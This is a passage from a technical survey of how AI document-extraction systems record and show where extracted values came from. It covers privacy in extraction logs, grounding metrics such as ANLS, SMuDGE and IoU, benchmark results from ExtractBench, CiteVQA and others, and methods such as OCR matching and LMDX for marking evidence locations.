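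Saxena and colleagues ran 420 investment questions twice through a system of eight AI agents. ProvenanceTrace classed 87.4 percent of the 23,093 resulting claims as supported. For general questions checked against Wikipedia, it classed 69.6 percent of 3,082 claims as supported. These figures don't show how accurate the checks were. A language model from the researchers' own company judged the support, and they had not yet compared its judgements with people's or the system with alternatives. The evidence for the investment questions also included the agents' own logs, so a false claim might count as supported because an agent had logged the same mistake earlier.

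*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) describes a system that stores evidence in a graph running from company to filing to page to passage, so every passage it retrieves comes with its complete path. Lunyakin compared the system with BM25, a standard keyword search, on 145 questions about company filings, using the same small language model to write the answers for both.

| | Lunyakin's graph | Keyword search |
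|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, strict scoring | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Match between cited and correct evidence (F1, maximum 1) | 0.515 | 0.463 |
| Retrieved evidence from the wrong company | 0 of 426 | 73 of 435 |
| Retrieved evidence from the wrong period, where the question named a year | 20.5% | 23.0% |

The graph slightly improved the citations but did not improve the answers. For a question about Amazon's net income in 2019, both systems answered correctly, but the keyword search ranked a page from Nike's annual report first. The graph returned only passages about Amazon, but two of them came from 2017, so they were the wrong evidence even though their paths were complete.

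The test was also easier than real work, because both systems searched only 189 passages selected in advance. Lunyakin did not measure whether the paths help people check answers faster or catch more errors. For extraction, the most useful part of the design is probably the fixed rule that evidence must come from the right company. An invoice system could similarly require every value to come from the file named in its record, so that it could not take a total from another invoice in the same email.

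### Personal and privileged data in the log

A full log can become a second archive of sensitive documents. Payslips contain salaries and bank details, and a law firm's files contain advice that the other side in a lawsuit has no right to see. If a system sends an entire invoice to a model once for each of 40 fields and logs every request in full, the log will contain 40 copies of the invoice. Anyone who can read the log can read the documents, and deleting the original file leaves the copies in the log.

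Much of this copying is unnecessary. The system can store the file once, under strict access controls, and log only its hash, the page numbers and the box. The extracted value has to remain readable somewhere, but the people who maintain the software don't need to see it.

Replacing values with hashes gives little protection when the values are easy to guess. There are only a million possible salaries between 0.00 and 9,999.99, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the one that matches the stored hash. For such data, including names and case numbers, Yamakawa requires a hash that also depends on a secret key.

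An organisation may also have to delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. Yamakawa's solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key to delete the data. The chain stays intact, but nobody can read the data. Before the data becomes unreadable, there can be an intermediate stage in which an independent custodian holds a recovery key, and a lawsuit or investigation stops all deletion.

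Once the key is gone, no one can check the value from the log, and Yamakawa warns that a court may not accept hashes alone. The organisation should therefore keep the readable version for as long as someone can dispute the value or the law requires it. After that, the hash can only confirm that a file is the one the lender processed. If an applicant kept the original payslip file, anyone with the secret key, where there is one, can hash the file and compare the result with the stored hash. A new scan of the same payslip would not match.

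## How well do current multimodal systems show where a value came from?

The evidence record for the invoice total contained a location because a clerk had marked it while correcting a misreading. Nobody marks the location of most values, so the software has to supply it. In tests published in 2026, the best systems found the right page roughly 85 to 90 percent of the time, but they marked the right spot on that page much less often. The size of the gap depends on what a test counts as the right spot.

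### Scoring only the text of an answer

The usual score for questions about documents, which gives near misses partial credit and ignores location, is called Average Normalised Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS). It counts edits, meaning the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the model's answer into the correct one. For each question:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer string)

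ANLS is the average similarity over all questions, with a similarity below 0.5 usually counted as 0. *Where is this coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the partial credit lets a benchmark forgive small OCR errors, such as "app1e" for "apple".

Partial credit makes little sense for amounts of money. If the correct total is "1,284.00" and the model returns "1,234.00", one of eight characters is wrong and the answer scores 0.875. "9,284.00", which would overcharge the customer by 8,000, gets the same score as "1284.00", which only lacks a comma. Both score 0.875.

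Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that when the correct answer is "12", the answer "26" earns half credit. By the definition above it earns nothing, because turning "26" into "12" takes two edits. But "16" would earn half credit, so their objection still holds. The same problem appears in answers from real models. For a question about which age group uses social media the most, the correct answer was "18-29 year olds". ANLS gave 0.93 to the wrong answer "18-24 year olds" and only 0.53 to "18-29 group", which names the right group.

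### Adding location to the score with SMuDGE

To fix this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues propose a score called SMuDGE (Semantics and Multimodal Document Grounded Evaluation). It combines a text score m with a location score g:

s = α × m + (1 − α) × g

The text score treats words much as ANLS does, but numbers must match exactly, except that they can differ by a factor of 100, a thousand, a million or a billion to allow for different units. Auditors should be wary of this exception, because it would accept $35 million for a contract worth $35,000.

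For the location score, a program searches the page's OCR words for the model's answer and for the correct answer. It then measures the distance d between the centres of the two places, adding the horizontal distance as a share of the page's width to the vertical distance as a share of its height. The score is

g = e^(−d/(1−d))

which is 1 if the places coincide, 0.78 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.37 at 0.5. An answer that is not on the page gets 0. (One worked example in the paper gives only 0.02 at a distance of 0.2, so the researchers may have used a steeper formula than the one they printed.)

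Nourbakhsh and colleagues recommend setting the adjustable weight α to 0.25, which gives location three quarters of the score. On one dataset, models that scored high at this setting also tended to have stated confidence that matched how often they were right.

Three researchers then compared pairs of answers that ANLS and SMuDGE had ranked differently, and agreed with SMuDGE in most cases on all three question sets, including the one about age groups. However, SMuDGE also penalizes people for rephrasing. Humans scored below two models on numeric questions, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute to answers such as "-16.1%" where the page had "(16.1%)", which means the same in accounting.

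SMuDGE is more useful for ranking models than for approving payments. Suppose again that a model returns 1,234.00 when the printed total is 1,284.00. The search tolerates small differences, so it would normally match the answer to the printed total and give it a location score of 1. The text score is 0, so the combined score is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. That is reasonable as a measure of whether the model read the right part of the page, but far too high for deciding whether to pay 1,234.00.

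Like any search made after the fact, the score also can't show where the model read its answer.

### Measuring the overlap of two boxes

When a system does return a box, tests usually compare it with a correct box by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the boxes overlap ÷ area they cover together

Suppose the correct box around "1,284.00" is 60 pixels wide and 12 high, an area of 720 square pixels. The system's box is the same size but sits 4 pixels too low. The boxes overlap in a strip of 60 by 8 pixels, or 480 square pixels. Together they cover 720 + 720 − 480 = 960 square pixels, so the IoU is 480 ÷ 960 = 0.5. If the system's box sits 5 pixels too low, the overlap shrinks to 420, the combined area grows to 1,020, and the IoU falls to 0.41.

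Most tests require at least 0.5, so the system passes at 4 pixels and fails at 5. On a page scanned at 150 dots per inch, the extra pixel is less than a fifth of a millimetre. On the 0 to 1,000 scale used for the invoice, a box around this number on an A4 page would fail if it were 3 units too low.

The same error has little effect on a larger target. A box that sits 5 pixels too low around a table 200 pixels high still has an IoU of 0.95. Small errors therefore lower scores much less on tests of locating whole tables and paragraphs than on tests of locating words.

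IoU also gives low scores to boxes that are too large. If the system marks the whole totals row, which is 500 pixels wide, and the box around the number is 60 pixels wide, the IoU is 60 ÷ 500 = 0.12. Yet the reviewer would see both the number and the label that identifies it as the total.

### Values and locations in business documents

ExtractBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, comes closest to the work of a data extraction company. Its 370 documents total 4,869 pages and cover 67 document types, including invoices, customs forms, tax returns and bankruptcy filings. It tests 14 systems: six versions of specialised extraction products, six multimodal models, and two coding agents, which are language models that can open files and write their own programs.

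ExtractBench avoids the trouble with ANLS. With few exceptions, a value has to match exactly after a program has put dates in a standard form and removed surplus spaces. It scores locations at two levels:

- **Page level:** the value is right and the system named the right page.
- **Word level:** the value is right and the system's box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a correct box around the words.

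A system gets no credit for a wrong value, even if the box around it is perfectly placed. If a value appears in several places, as the invoice total does, the answer key can list all of them, and the system may point to any one.

The result is a grounding F1, which combines precision (the share of the returned locations that are right) with recall (the share of the required locations that the system found):

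F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, a system might return 80 locations for 100 fields, with 60 of those locations correct. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.67.

| System | Correct values (F1, %) | Page-level grounding (F1, %) | Word-level grounding (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 84.9 | 46.4 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4 | 71.7 | 43.3 |
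| LlamaExtract Agentic | 89.5 | 66.1 | 44.1 |
| LlamaExtract Cost-Effective | 86.8 | 64.2 | 40.4 |
| Extend Max Context | 86.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Datalab | 64.5 | 48.5 | 2.0 |
| Multimodal models and coding agents (8 systems) | 47.9 to 93.6 | 0 | 0 |

The value scores cover all the documents, while the grounding scores cover only those with verified boxes, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Even so, a system's rank on values is a poor guide to its rank on locations. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 93.6 percent on values, better than every product but one, but returned no locations.

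The zeros reflect only what these systems return by default. The multimodal models were prompted for JSON matching the schema, with no mention of locations, so the zeros don't show how well the models could mark a location if asked.

Paying more for LlamaExtract mainly improved how well it identified the correct page. The Cost-Effective version costs 1.0 cent per page and the Agentic Plus version 8.1 cents. Agentic Plus scored 21 points higher at page level but only 6 points higher at word level.

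### Long documents

Most systems extracted short documents well. On documents of more than 50 pages, some of them lost most of the values:

| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | More than 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2% | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |
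| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4% | 76.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% |

The systems mostly dropped whole records rather than misreading them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to limits on how much a model can process in one pass. On tables with more than a thousand rows, every multimodal model scored below 10 percent.

Location accuracy also fell on long documents. The page-level scores of Extend and Datalab dropped from about 60 percent on short documents to zero, while LlamaExtract Agentic Plus fell only from 89.7 to 87.1 percent. The benchmark has only 20 long documents, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a company that has tested a product only on three-page invoices still knows little about how it will handle a 200-page loan agreement.

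### How far to trust ExtractBench

The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, and the most expensive version of LlamaExtract came first on values, pages and words. This doesn't make the results wrong. The researchers published the documents and the scoring code, so competitors can repeat the test, and even LlamaExtract's top word-level score was low, at 46.4 percent.

The choice of competitors matters more, because GPT-5.4 Nano is a small, cheap model and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran with its reasoning set to low. The table on long documents therefore shows how inexpensive models perform in a single pass, and stronger models might well do better.

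The boxes in the answer key may also favour some systems. For scanned forms, one of the extraction systems proposed a box for each field, and a person accepted, corrected or redrew it. An accepted box keeps that system's margins, so a product that draws margins the same way has an advantage where a difference of 5 pixels can separate a pass from a fail.

### Asking multimodal models for the evidence

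*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 multimodal models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging about 41 pages each. The prompt told each model to answer the question and mark every piece of evidence with a page number and a box. The evidence had to be a complete element, such as a paragraph, table or figure, so models were not allowed to mark a single table row.

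Their main measure is Strict Attributed Accuracy. A question counts as correct if it meets both of these conditions:

- Another language model rates the answer at least 4 out of 5.
- The evidence is good, which means either that the judging model rates its relevance at least 4 out of 5, or that the boxes find at least 60 percent of the crucial elements with an IoU of 0.5 or more.

An element is crucial if a strong model could no longer answer the question once the researchers had hidden it.

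| Model | Answer score | Strict Attributed Accuracy | Crucial pages found | Crucial elements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4% | 31.0% |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1 | 64.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9% | 7.7% |
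| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5 | 31.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the best answer score of all 20 models, but its answer and evidence were both good for only 59.0 percent of the questions. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well and managed 17.5 percent. Someone choosing between the two by their answers would see hardly any difference. (The answer score is an average rating converted to a scale of 100, so 87.1 does not mean that 87.1 percent of the answers were right.)

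One question asked for the hourly rates of a technical lead and a programmer in each of a contract's five optional one-year extensions. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for the technical lead, but it marked the wrong price table in the contract, where the first figure was $145. A reviewer who relied on the marked table would have replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

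Evidence was harder to find when it was spread over several documents, as it often is with a contract and its amendments. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 68.9 percent of the crucial elements when one document contained the whole answer and 55.3 percent when several each contained part of it.

### What went wrong in the failed answers

Ma and colleagues classified each model's failures. In 35 to 52 percent of them, depending on the model, the answer was right but the model gave the wrong page, drew no box, or boxed the wrong element on the right page. In only 1 to 5 percent, the model gave the right answer and boxed the right element but drew the box badly. The rest, roughly half, were wrong answers.

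The researchers conclude that the models cite the wrong evidence, rather than just drawing boxes badly. The contract example supports this convincingly, but the 1 to 5 percent figure partly reflects how they built the measure. A badly drawn box can pass if the judging model rates its content as relevant, so it isn't counted as a failure.

GPT-5.4 must have passed some questions only because the judge accepted evidence whose boxes failed the overlap test. It found 31.0 percent of the crucial elements on average. Even if every success only just met the 60 percent requirement, at most 31.0 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 52 percent of the questions could have met it. The model passed 59.0 percent, so at least 7 percent of all questions passed this way. "Strict" is a slightly misleading name, although accepting a useful but untidy box is probably closer to what a reviewer would do.

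The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the models in the test. On 200 samples its average ratings differed from those of human experts by at most 0.16 points out of 5. But it may still have disagreed with the experts about individual answers, since ratings that were too high and too low would cancel out in the average.

### Image size and the gap between open and closed models

The page format differed between models. The Gemini models received the PDF files directly, and GPT-5.4 received page images at 150 dots per inch. For most of the open models, the researchers shrank each page to fit within 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which left a line of small print about 7 pixels high.

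When Ma and colleagues shrank pages further for Qwen3-VL-235B, halving the number of pixels lowered its answer score only from 72.3 to 66.8 but cut its Strict Attributed Accuracy from 22.5 to 11.8. Companies often shrink page images to save money. If they check only whether the answers are still right, they can lose nearly half of their usable evidence without noticing.

Image size explains only part of the gap, though. Qwen3.6-Plus, a closed model, received the larger images and still scored below the best open model. Gemini may also have had an advantage, because the researchers built the questions from evidence collected with high-performance models such as Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

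### Model size and training

De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, made the search much easier. Each of their 10,535 test questions concerns a single page and has its evidence in a single element, which they identified by masking parts of the page. They tested sixteen open models with up to 38 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table gives the F1 for boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, averaged over the seven collections from which the questions came:

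| Model family | 2 to 3 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion | 32 to 38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9% | 14.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8.3% | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.9% | 8.9% | 14.0% |
| InternVL3 | 7.6% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 4.3% |

Larger models usually did better, but larger InternVL3 models did slightly worse than smaller ones. In the Qwen3-VL family, increasing the size from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised average answer accuracy only from 60 to 64 percent but almost tripled the box score. Again, answer accuracy does not reliably indicate whether a model can show its evidence.

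Training improved the box score more than increasing model size did. De Grandis and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on similar examples for 24 hours on two graphics processors. Its box score rose from 14.9 to 65.6 percent, far above the 32-billion-parameter version's score. Its answer accuracy stayed almost the same. Some of the gain may come from learning how this benchmark draws its boxes, since the training examples and the test used the same labelling method. An organisation with unusual forms would have to test whether the improvement carries over to them.

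Most models also marked evidence better when they didn't have to answer the question. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 29.1 percent when it was given the correct answer and asked only to find its source, compared with 14.9 percent when it had to do both. This supports finding the source in a separate step after extraction.

### Why the benchmarks seem to disagree

The best score is 46.4 percent in one test, 76.0 in another and 40.4 (without extra training) in the third. These numbers answer different questions:

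| | ExtractBench | CiteVQA | DocAttriBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the prompt ask models for a location? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the system has to mark | Words | Whole paragraphs, tables or figures | Whole paragraphs, tables or figures |
| Average pages per document | 13 | 41 | 1 |
| What counts as success | Right value, and an IoU of at least 0.5 | Good answer, and evidence that either overlaps enough or seems relevant to a judge | An IoU of at least 0.5 |
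| Systems tested | Products, agents and mostly small models | Large closed models and open models | Open models up to 38 billion parameters |

CiteVQA has the highest score even though its documents are the longest, probably because it accepts larger targets and imprecise boxes and tests stronger models. Even if a system scored perfectly on it, a reviewer would still have to find the right row in each marked table.

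Results are more consistent across the tests at page level. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus scored 84.9 percent, and the four best models in CiteVQA found between 83 and 92 percent of the crucial pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 90.3 percent of the pages but only 27.4 percent of the elements. These systems usually find the right page, and their main difficulty is marking the right place on it.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SciEGQA*, tested this step alone. They gave models the correct pages of scientific papers, with 1,623 questions, and asked them to mark the regions that contained the evidence. The share of questions on which a model succeeded depended heavily on the overlap required:

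| Model | Average IoU of at least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.2% | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.1% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

GPT-5.2 nearly matches Qwen3.5-397B at the lowest IoU threshold but falls far behind at the highest. A vendor could accurately describe the same set of boxes as 49 percent correct or 5 percent correct, depending on the threshold, so a grounding score means very little if the threshold isn't reported with it.

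### What a reviewer needs from a box

A reviewer doesn't calculate overlaps. Suppose a system returns the correct total of 1,284.00 together with one of these locations:

| Location returned | Page level | Word level | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact box around the total on page 3 | Pass | Pass | The total |
| The same box, 5 pixels too low | Pass | Fail | The total, partly cut off |
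| Box around the whole totals row | Pass | Fail | The total with its label |
| Box around the net amount | Pass | Fail | A different amount |
| "Page 3" without a box | Pass | Fail | A page to search |

The word-level test rejects both the box around the totals row, which may be the most helpful of all, and the misleading box around the net amount, while the page-level test accepts both. For the best product in ExtractBench, the share of values with a location that a reviewer could use is probably between 46 and 85 percent, and a narrower estimate isn't possible from the published scores.

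The range makes a large difference to review time. In the earlier example of 400,000 values, checking all of them took about 3,300 hours without locations and 560 hours with them. If 46 percent of the values had a usable box and reviewers had to search for the rest, checking would take about 2,000 hours, compared with about 1,000 at 85 percent. A value with a misleading box might take longer to check than one with no box, because the reviewer looks in the wrong place first.

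Yu and colleagues ran a test closer to the reviewer's situation. They cropped the regions each model had marked and gave only those crops to a fixed second model, which had to answer the question. It answered 77.0 percent of the questions correctly from regions drawn by people and 41.2 percent from GPT-5.2's regions. The 41.2 percent is more than twice the share of questions on which GPT-5.2's regions reached an IoU of 0.5.

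Many of the boxes that failed the overlap test must therefore have contained enough to answer the question. Guessing is unlikely to explain the difference, because the second model answered only 5 percent correctly with InternVL3-38B's regions, which were almost all in the wrong place. The best result for any model's regions was 52.8 percent, from a small model with extra training, but this was still far below the result for human-drawn regions.

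People don't agree perfectly about boxes either. Ma and colleagues point out that in an earlier dataset, ViDoRe V3, different annotators' boxes for the same evidence had an average IoU of only 0.50. Some annotators marked larger areas of the page than others. People can do much better with clear rules. Yu and colleagues defined what counted as a complete region and called in a third annotator whenever two boxes had an IoU below 0.9.

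### Newer models

Scores have risen quickly from one model version to the next. In CiteVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Strict Attributed Accuracy of 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 76.0. GPT-5.2 scored 33.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 59.0. The two Gemini models' answer scores differed by only 4 points, so most of the improvement was in the evidence they cited. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so current systems may score higher.

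A company can use a fairly small test to measure how well a current system locates values in the company's own documents. It could draw 200 extracted values at random, have the system give a location for each, and have someone record whether the marked area shows both the value and the label that identifies it. The result would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The test should include the longest documents the company receives and use the same image size as the live system.

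## How can a system be made to point to the right place?

Current systems usually find the right page but often mark the wrong place on it. Developers have tried to fix this by searching the page for the value afterwards, by changing what the model returns, and by adding other models and tools. The total on the example invoice is a good test for these methods because it is printed three times.

### Matching the value to OCR words

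The simplest method leaves the extraction model unchanged and looks for its answer in the document:

1. OCR reads every page and stores each word with its box.
2. The model returns the total as "1,284.00".
3. A program searches the OCR words for that text.
4. If it finds nothing, it tries a looser search, for example one that tolerates a wrong character.
5. It returns the box around the match, or one box around several matching words.

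Step 3 finds three matches on the invoice. A program that takes the first will point to the summary on page 1, which is harmless as long as all three amounts agree.

Other fields are harder to locate by searching for their value, because the same value can appear in several places. In a sample invoice from Microsoft's documentation for its Azure text recognition service, "$10.00" is the unit price of one item, the line amount of another, and the sales tax. Searching for "$10.00" to locate the sales tax would also find the other two.

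A program can break such ties by looking at the surrounding words. *DRISHTIKON* (Kasuba, Chaudhuri and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives each region of a page a score. The score rises with the similarity between the region's text and the answer, depends partly on the text's length, and falls if the box is very short or the text seems irrelevant. The program then returns the best regions above a threshold. This should favour "SALES TAX $10.00" over the two line items. It wouldn't separate the three invoice totals if each has the word "total" beside it, so returning all three would be best.

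Kasuba and colleagues tested their method on 509 questions about 70 Indian government circulars. Even when they supplied the correct answer, the F1 score was 69.1 percent for finding the right lines and 54.6 percent for finding the right words. When a language model supplied the answer instead, the score for lines fell to 48.1 percent.

The number of lines the program may return also matters. With a limit of one, 85.7 percent of the returned lines were right, but the program found only 41.8 percent of the lines it should have found. With a limit of ten, these figures were 65.1 and 73.7 percent. A reviewer who wants all the evidence therefore has to look at more irrelevant lines.

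### Reformatted, misread and calculated values

Matching fails if the value is no longer written as it is on the page. A search for 1284.00 won't find "1,284.00", and a search for 2026-03-03 won't find "3 March 2026". The program should therefore search for the text the model returned before normalisation, which is another reason to store that text.

Looser searches can help with misreadings, but they are risky for amounts. *ARIAL* (Mohammadshirazi, Guha Neogi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for an exact match, for text that differs by at most two single-character edits, and for text with a similar meaning. If the model misreads the total as 1,234.00, the search can still find the printed 1,284.00, which differs by one digit, and a reviewer who checks the box will see the mistake.

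But 1,284.00 is also only two edits from the net amount, 1,200.00. If a bad scan made all three totals illegible to the OCR software, a two-edit search could put the box around the net amount. For amounts of money, requiring an exact match is safer, or at least labeling every looser match so that nobody mistakes it for confirmation.

Chen, Giovannini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs*, used an even looser fallback, searching for the first word of the answer if their program couldn't find the whole answer. For "EUR 1,284.00", the first word is "EUR", which could match any amount in euros.

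Calculated values are the hardest case. If a lender averages the salaries on six payslips, a search of the payslips for that average should find nothing. But if the average happens to equal one of the six salaries, the search will find that salary, and the calculated value will look copied.

### Citing lines of text during extraction

A model can also name the location while it extracts the value. In the method that Perot, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LMDX*, developed at Google, OCR first divides the page into lines. The program then adds two numbers to each line, giving the horizontal and vertical position of its centre on a grid of 100 by 100. The totals row might reach the model as:

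Total due 1,284.00 44|83

The numbers show the model where the line is on the page and identify the line. The model has to return the value and the identifier, here "1,284.00 44|83". A program looks up the line and checks that it contains exactly this value. If it does, the program draws the smallest box that encloses the matching words. If the model returned 1,234.00 instead, the check would fail and the program would discard the value.

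LMDX splits a document into pages, sends each page to the model, and then joins the results. On the example invoice, the model might find the total on pages 1 and 3, so the output could contain it twice, each time with its own location. Having both locations is useful for an evidence record, although other code would have to check that the amounts agree. If page 3 contains both the totals row and the remittance slip, the model has to return one of them. LMDX collects 16 answers per page and keeps the most common one.

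Perot and colleagues write that the check discards all hallucinations, but it only removes text that is not on the cited line. It can't tell whether the line answers the question. If the model returned the net amount as the total, with the correct identifier for its line, the wrong total would pass. An OCR error would pass too, because the model and the check use the same OCR text. But the box would still lead a reviewer to the printed number.

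The log should record each discarded value, so that its empty field doesn't look like one that the invoice left blank.

Perot and colleagues tested location only for values that their two models had extracted correctly. Without training on the test's document types, the models gave the right line for 88 to 94 percent of these values. With 50 or more training documents, the figure rose to at least 98 percent. These results are much better than the word-level scores in ExtractBench, but the test was easier. A box passed if more than 80 percent of it was inside the correct line, even if it was around the wrong word.

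Extraction was much weaker. One of the models had an F1 score of 39.7 percent on advertising order forms without training on such forms. The location score covers only the correct values, so it can be high even when many values are wrong or missing.

When Perot and colleagues replaced the coordinates with plain line numbers, the F1 score for extraction fell by 15 points, so the coordinates also helped the model understand the layout. When they let the model skip absent fields instead of returning null, the score fell by almost 7 points. An explicit null therefore helps accuracy as well as the audit.

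LMDX can't reliably locate anything smaller than a line. If a line item lists one unit at 1,284.00 and a line total of 1,284.00, the same text appears twice, and the method can't reliably choose between the two. LMDX also depends on OCR to group words correctly. In principle any language model can follow the format, but the published results come from models that Perot and colleagues had trained to use it.

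### Training a model to write coordinates

A multimodal model can skip OCR and write the coordinates of a box's corners as part of its answer. *VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) first tested this on questions about Wikipedia pages, using a model with 72 billion parameters that had not been trained for the task. The model answered 60.4 percent of the questions correctly, but only 1.5 percent of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5.

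They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 87,000 questions, each paired with a page image, the correct answer and the correct box. As in ordinary text training, the model had to predict each next token of the correct output, including the coordinates. This method treats a coordinate as a string of characters rather than a distance, so it does not necessarily penalise a slightly misplaced box less than one at the other end of the page.

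The trained model put 54.2 percent of its boxes in the right place. The same kind of training on medical papers raised the share from 1.5 to 68.2 percent. The targets were whole passages, tables and figures, which are easier to locate than a single number. Learning to draw boxes reduced accuracy on the Wikipedia questions only slightly, from 67.6 percent for a model that Ma, Zhuang and colleagues trained without boxes to 65.2 percent for the one trained with them.

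The training did not transfer well to other layouts:

| Trained on | Correct boxes on Wikipedia pages | Correct boxes on medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Medical papers | 0.2% | 68.2% |
| Both, plus other web pages | 58.1% | 67.6% |

A company that trains a model on its current suppliers' invoices should therefore retest it when a new supplier uses a different design. Small technical choices can also matter. When the researchers stopped randomly cropping the training images, the Wikipedia model improved slightly on Wikipedia but fell from 27.8 to 1.7 percent on medical papers.

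Ma, Zhuang and colleagues also examined 50 errors on the Wikipedia test. The model had marked the wrong section of the document in 43 of them and had drawn the box badly around the right section in only 4, so enlarging every box a little would not have solved the problem.

On the example invoice, the training examples would determine which of the three totals a model like this marks. If the totals row was always marked in those examples, the model would probably mark the total on page 3. The method doesn't ensure that the box contains the value, but a company can check this by running OCR on the marked area and comparing the text with the model's answer.

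### Correcting the boxes during training

*DocVAL* (Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed training signal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model, received about 102,000 questions with the correct answers and boxes, and wrote out how to find each answer on the page. A rule-based program scored these explanations for correct text, correct location and consistent reasoning, and rejected about 7 percent of them.

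A smaller model, Gemma3-12B, learned from the accepted explanations. It then made its own predictions on further examples, and the program returned corrections for the next round of training. Suppose the model marks the net amount at (700, 780, 790, 800) when the total is at (700, 820, 790, 840). The correction is the difference between the corners:

(0, +40, 0, +40)

The program also compares the box with the text regions on the page, so it can report that the model selected a subtotal instead of the total. After training, the model needs neither the program nor OCR.

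Guha Neogi and colleagues measured location accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On the DocVQA questions about scanned documents, DocVAL scored 82.4. Training on the unfiltered explanations gave 63.7, and filtering without detailed corrections gave 76.1. Removing the written explanations from training lowered the score by 17 points. The researchers did not report a location score for Gemma3-12B before training, so the total gain from training is unknown.

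The 82.4 calls for caution because the test questions came from the same filtered collection as the training examples, so the filter had already removed cases that the large model handled badly. The highest thresholds are also very strict for small text. A box 12 pixels high passes at 0.95 only if its vertical position is off by less than a third of a pixel. A model can do well at that level only by reproducing the margins of the labelled boxes, which may be of little use on documents that someone else labelled.

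Repeated values also complicate this kind of training. If the label for the total gives only the totals row, the program will wrongly correct a model that marks the equally valid total on the remittance slip. A company that builds its own training set should list every acceptable location for each value.

### A separate localiser for a closed model

A company can't retrain a model whose weights it doesn't have, unless the vendor offers this as a service. Chen and colleagues therefore built DocExplainerV0, a separate localiser that estimates where another model's answer appears on the page. It combines numerical representations of the page image and the text, and a small network, the only part that needs training, turns them into the four coordinates of a box.

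They compared it with two alternatives on BoundingDocs, a collection of questions about invoices, contracts, forms and other documents. One was to ask the model itself for a box, and the other was to search for its answer in the OCR text:

| System (2025) | Text score (ANLS, maximum 1) | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked for a box | 0.737 | 0.031 |
| Qwen (7 billion parameters), asked for a box | 0.691 | 0.048 |
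| Qwen with DocExplainerV0 | 0.689 | 0.188 |
| Qwen with OCR matching | 0.690 | 0.494 |
| SmolVLM (2.2 billion parameters), asked for a box | 0.527 | 0.011 |
| SmolVLM with DocExplainerV0 | 0.572 | 0.175 |
| SmolVLM with OCR matching | 0.556 | 0.405 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best text score in this table, but its boxes barely overlapped the correct ones. The localiser raised Qwen's mean IoU about fourfold, but the simple search did more than twice as well as the localiser.

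The low scores for the models' own boxes may partly reflect the prompt, which asked for the top left corner, width and height. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues describe models such as GPT-4o and an earlier Qwen version as giving two opposite corners instead. If a model gave the total's correct corners, (700, 820, 790, 840), and the test read the last two numbers as width and height, the box would run off the page. Even if cut off at the page edge, its IoU with the correct box would be only 0.03. Chen and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but it is worth looking at a few of a model's boxes before concluding that it can't locate anything.

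BoundingDocs also favours OCR matching. Every answer appears word for word in the document, and Chen and colleagues used only questions whose answer fits in a single box. The search used the OCR words and positions supplied with the dataset. These conditions exclude most of the cases where matching fails, such as calculated averages and contract dates that depend on an amendment. Chen and colleagues designed the localiser partly for answers that are not printed on the page, but this dataset can't show how well it handles them.

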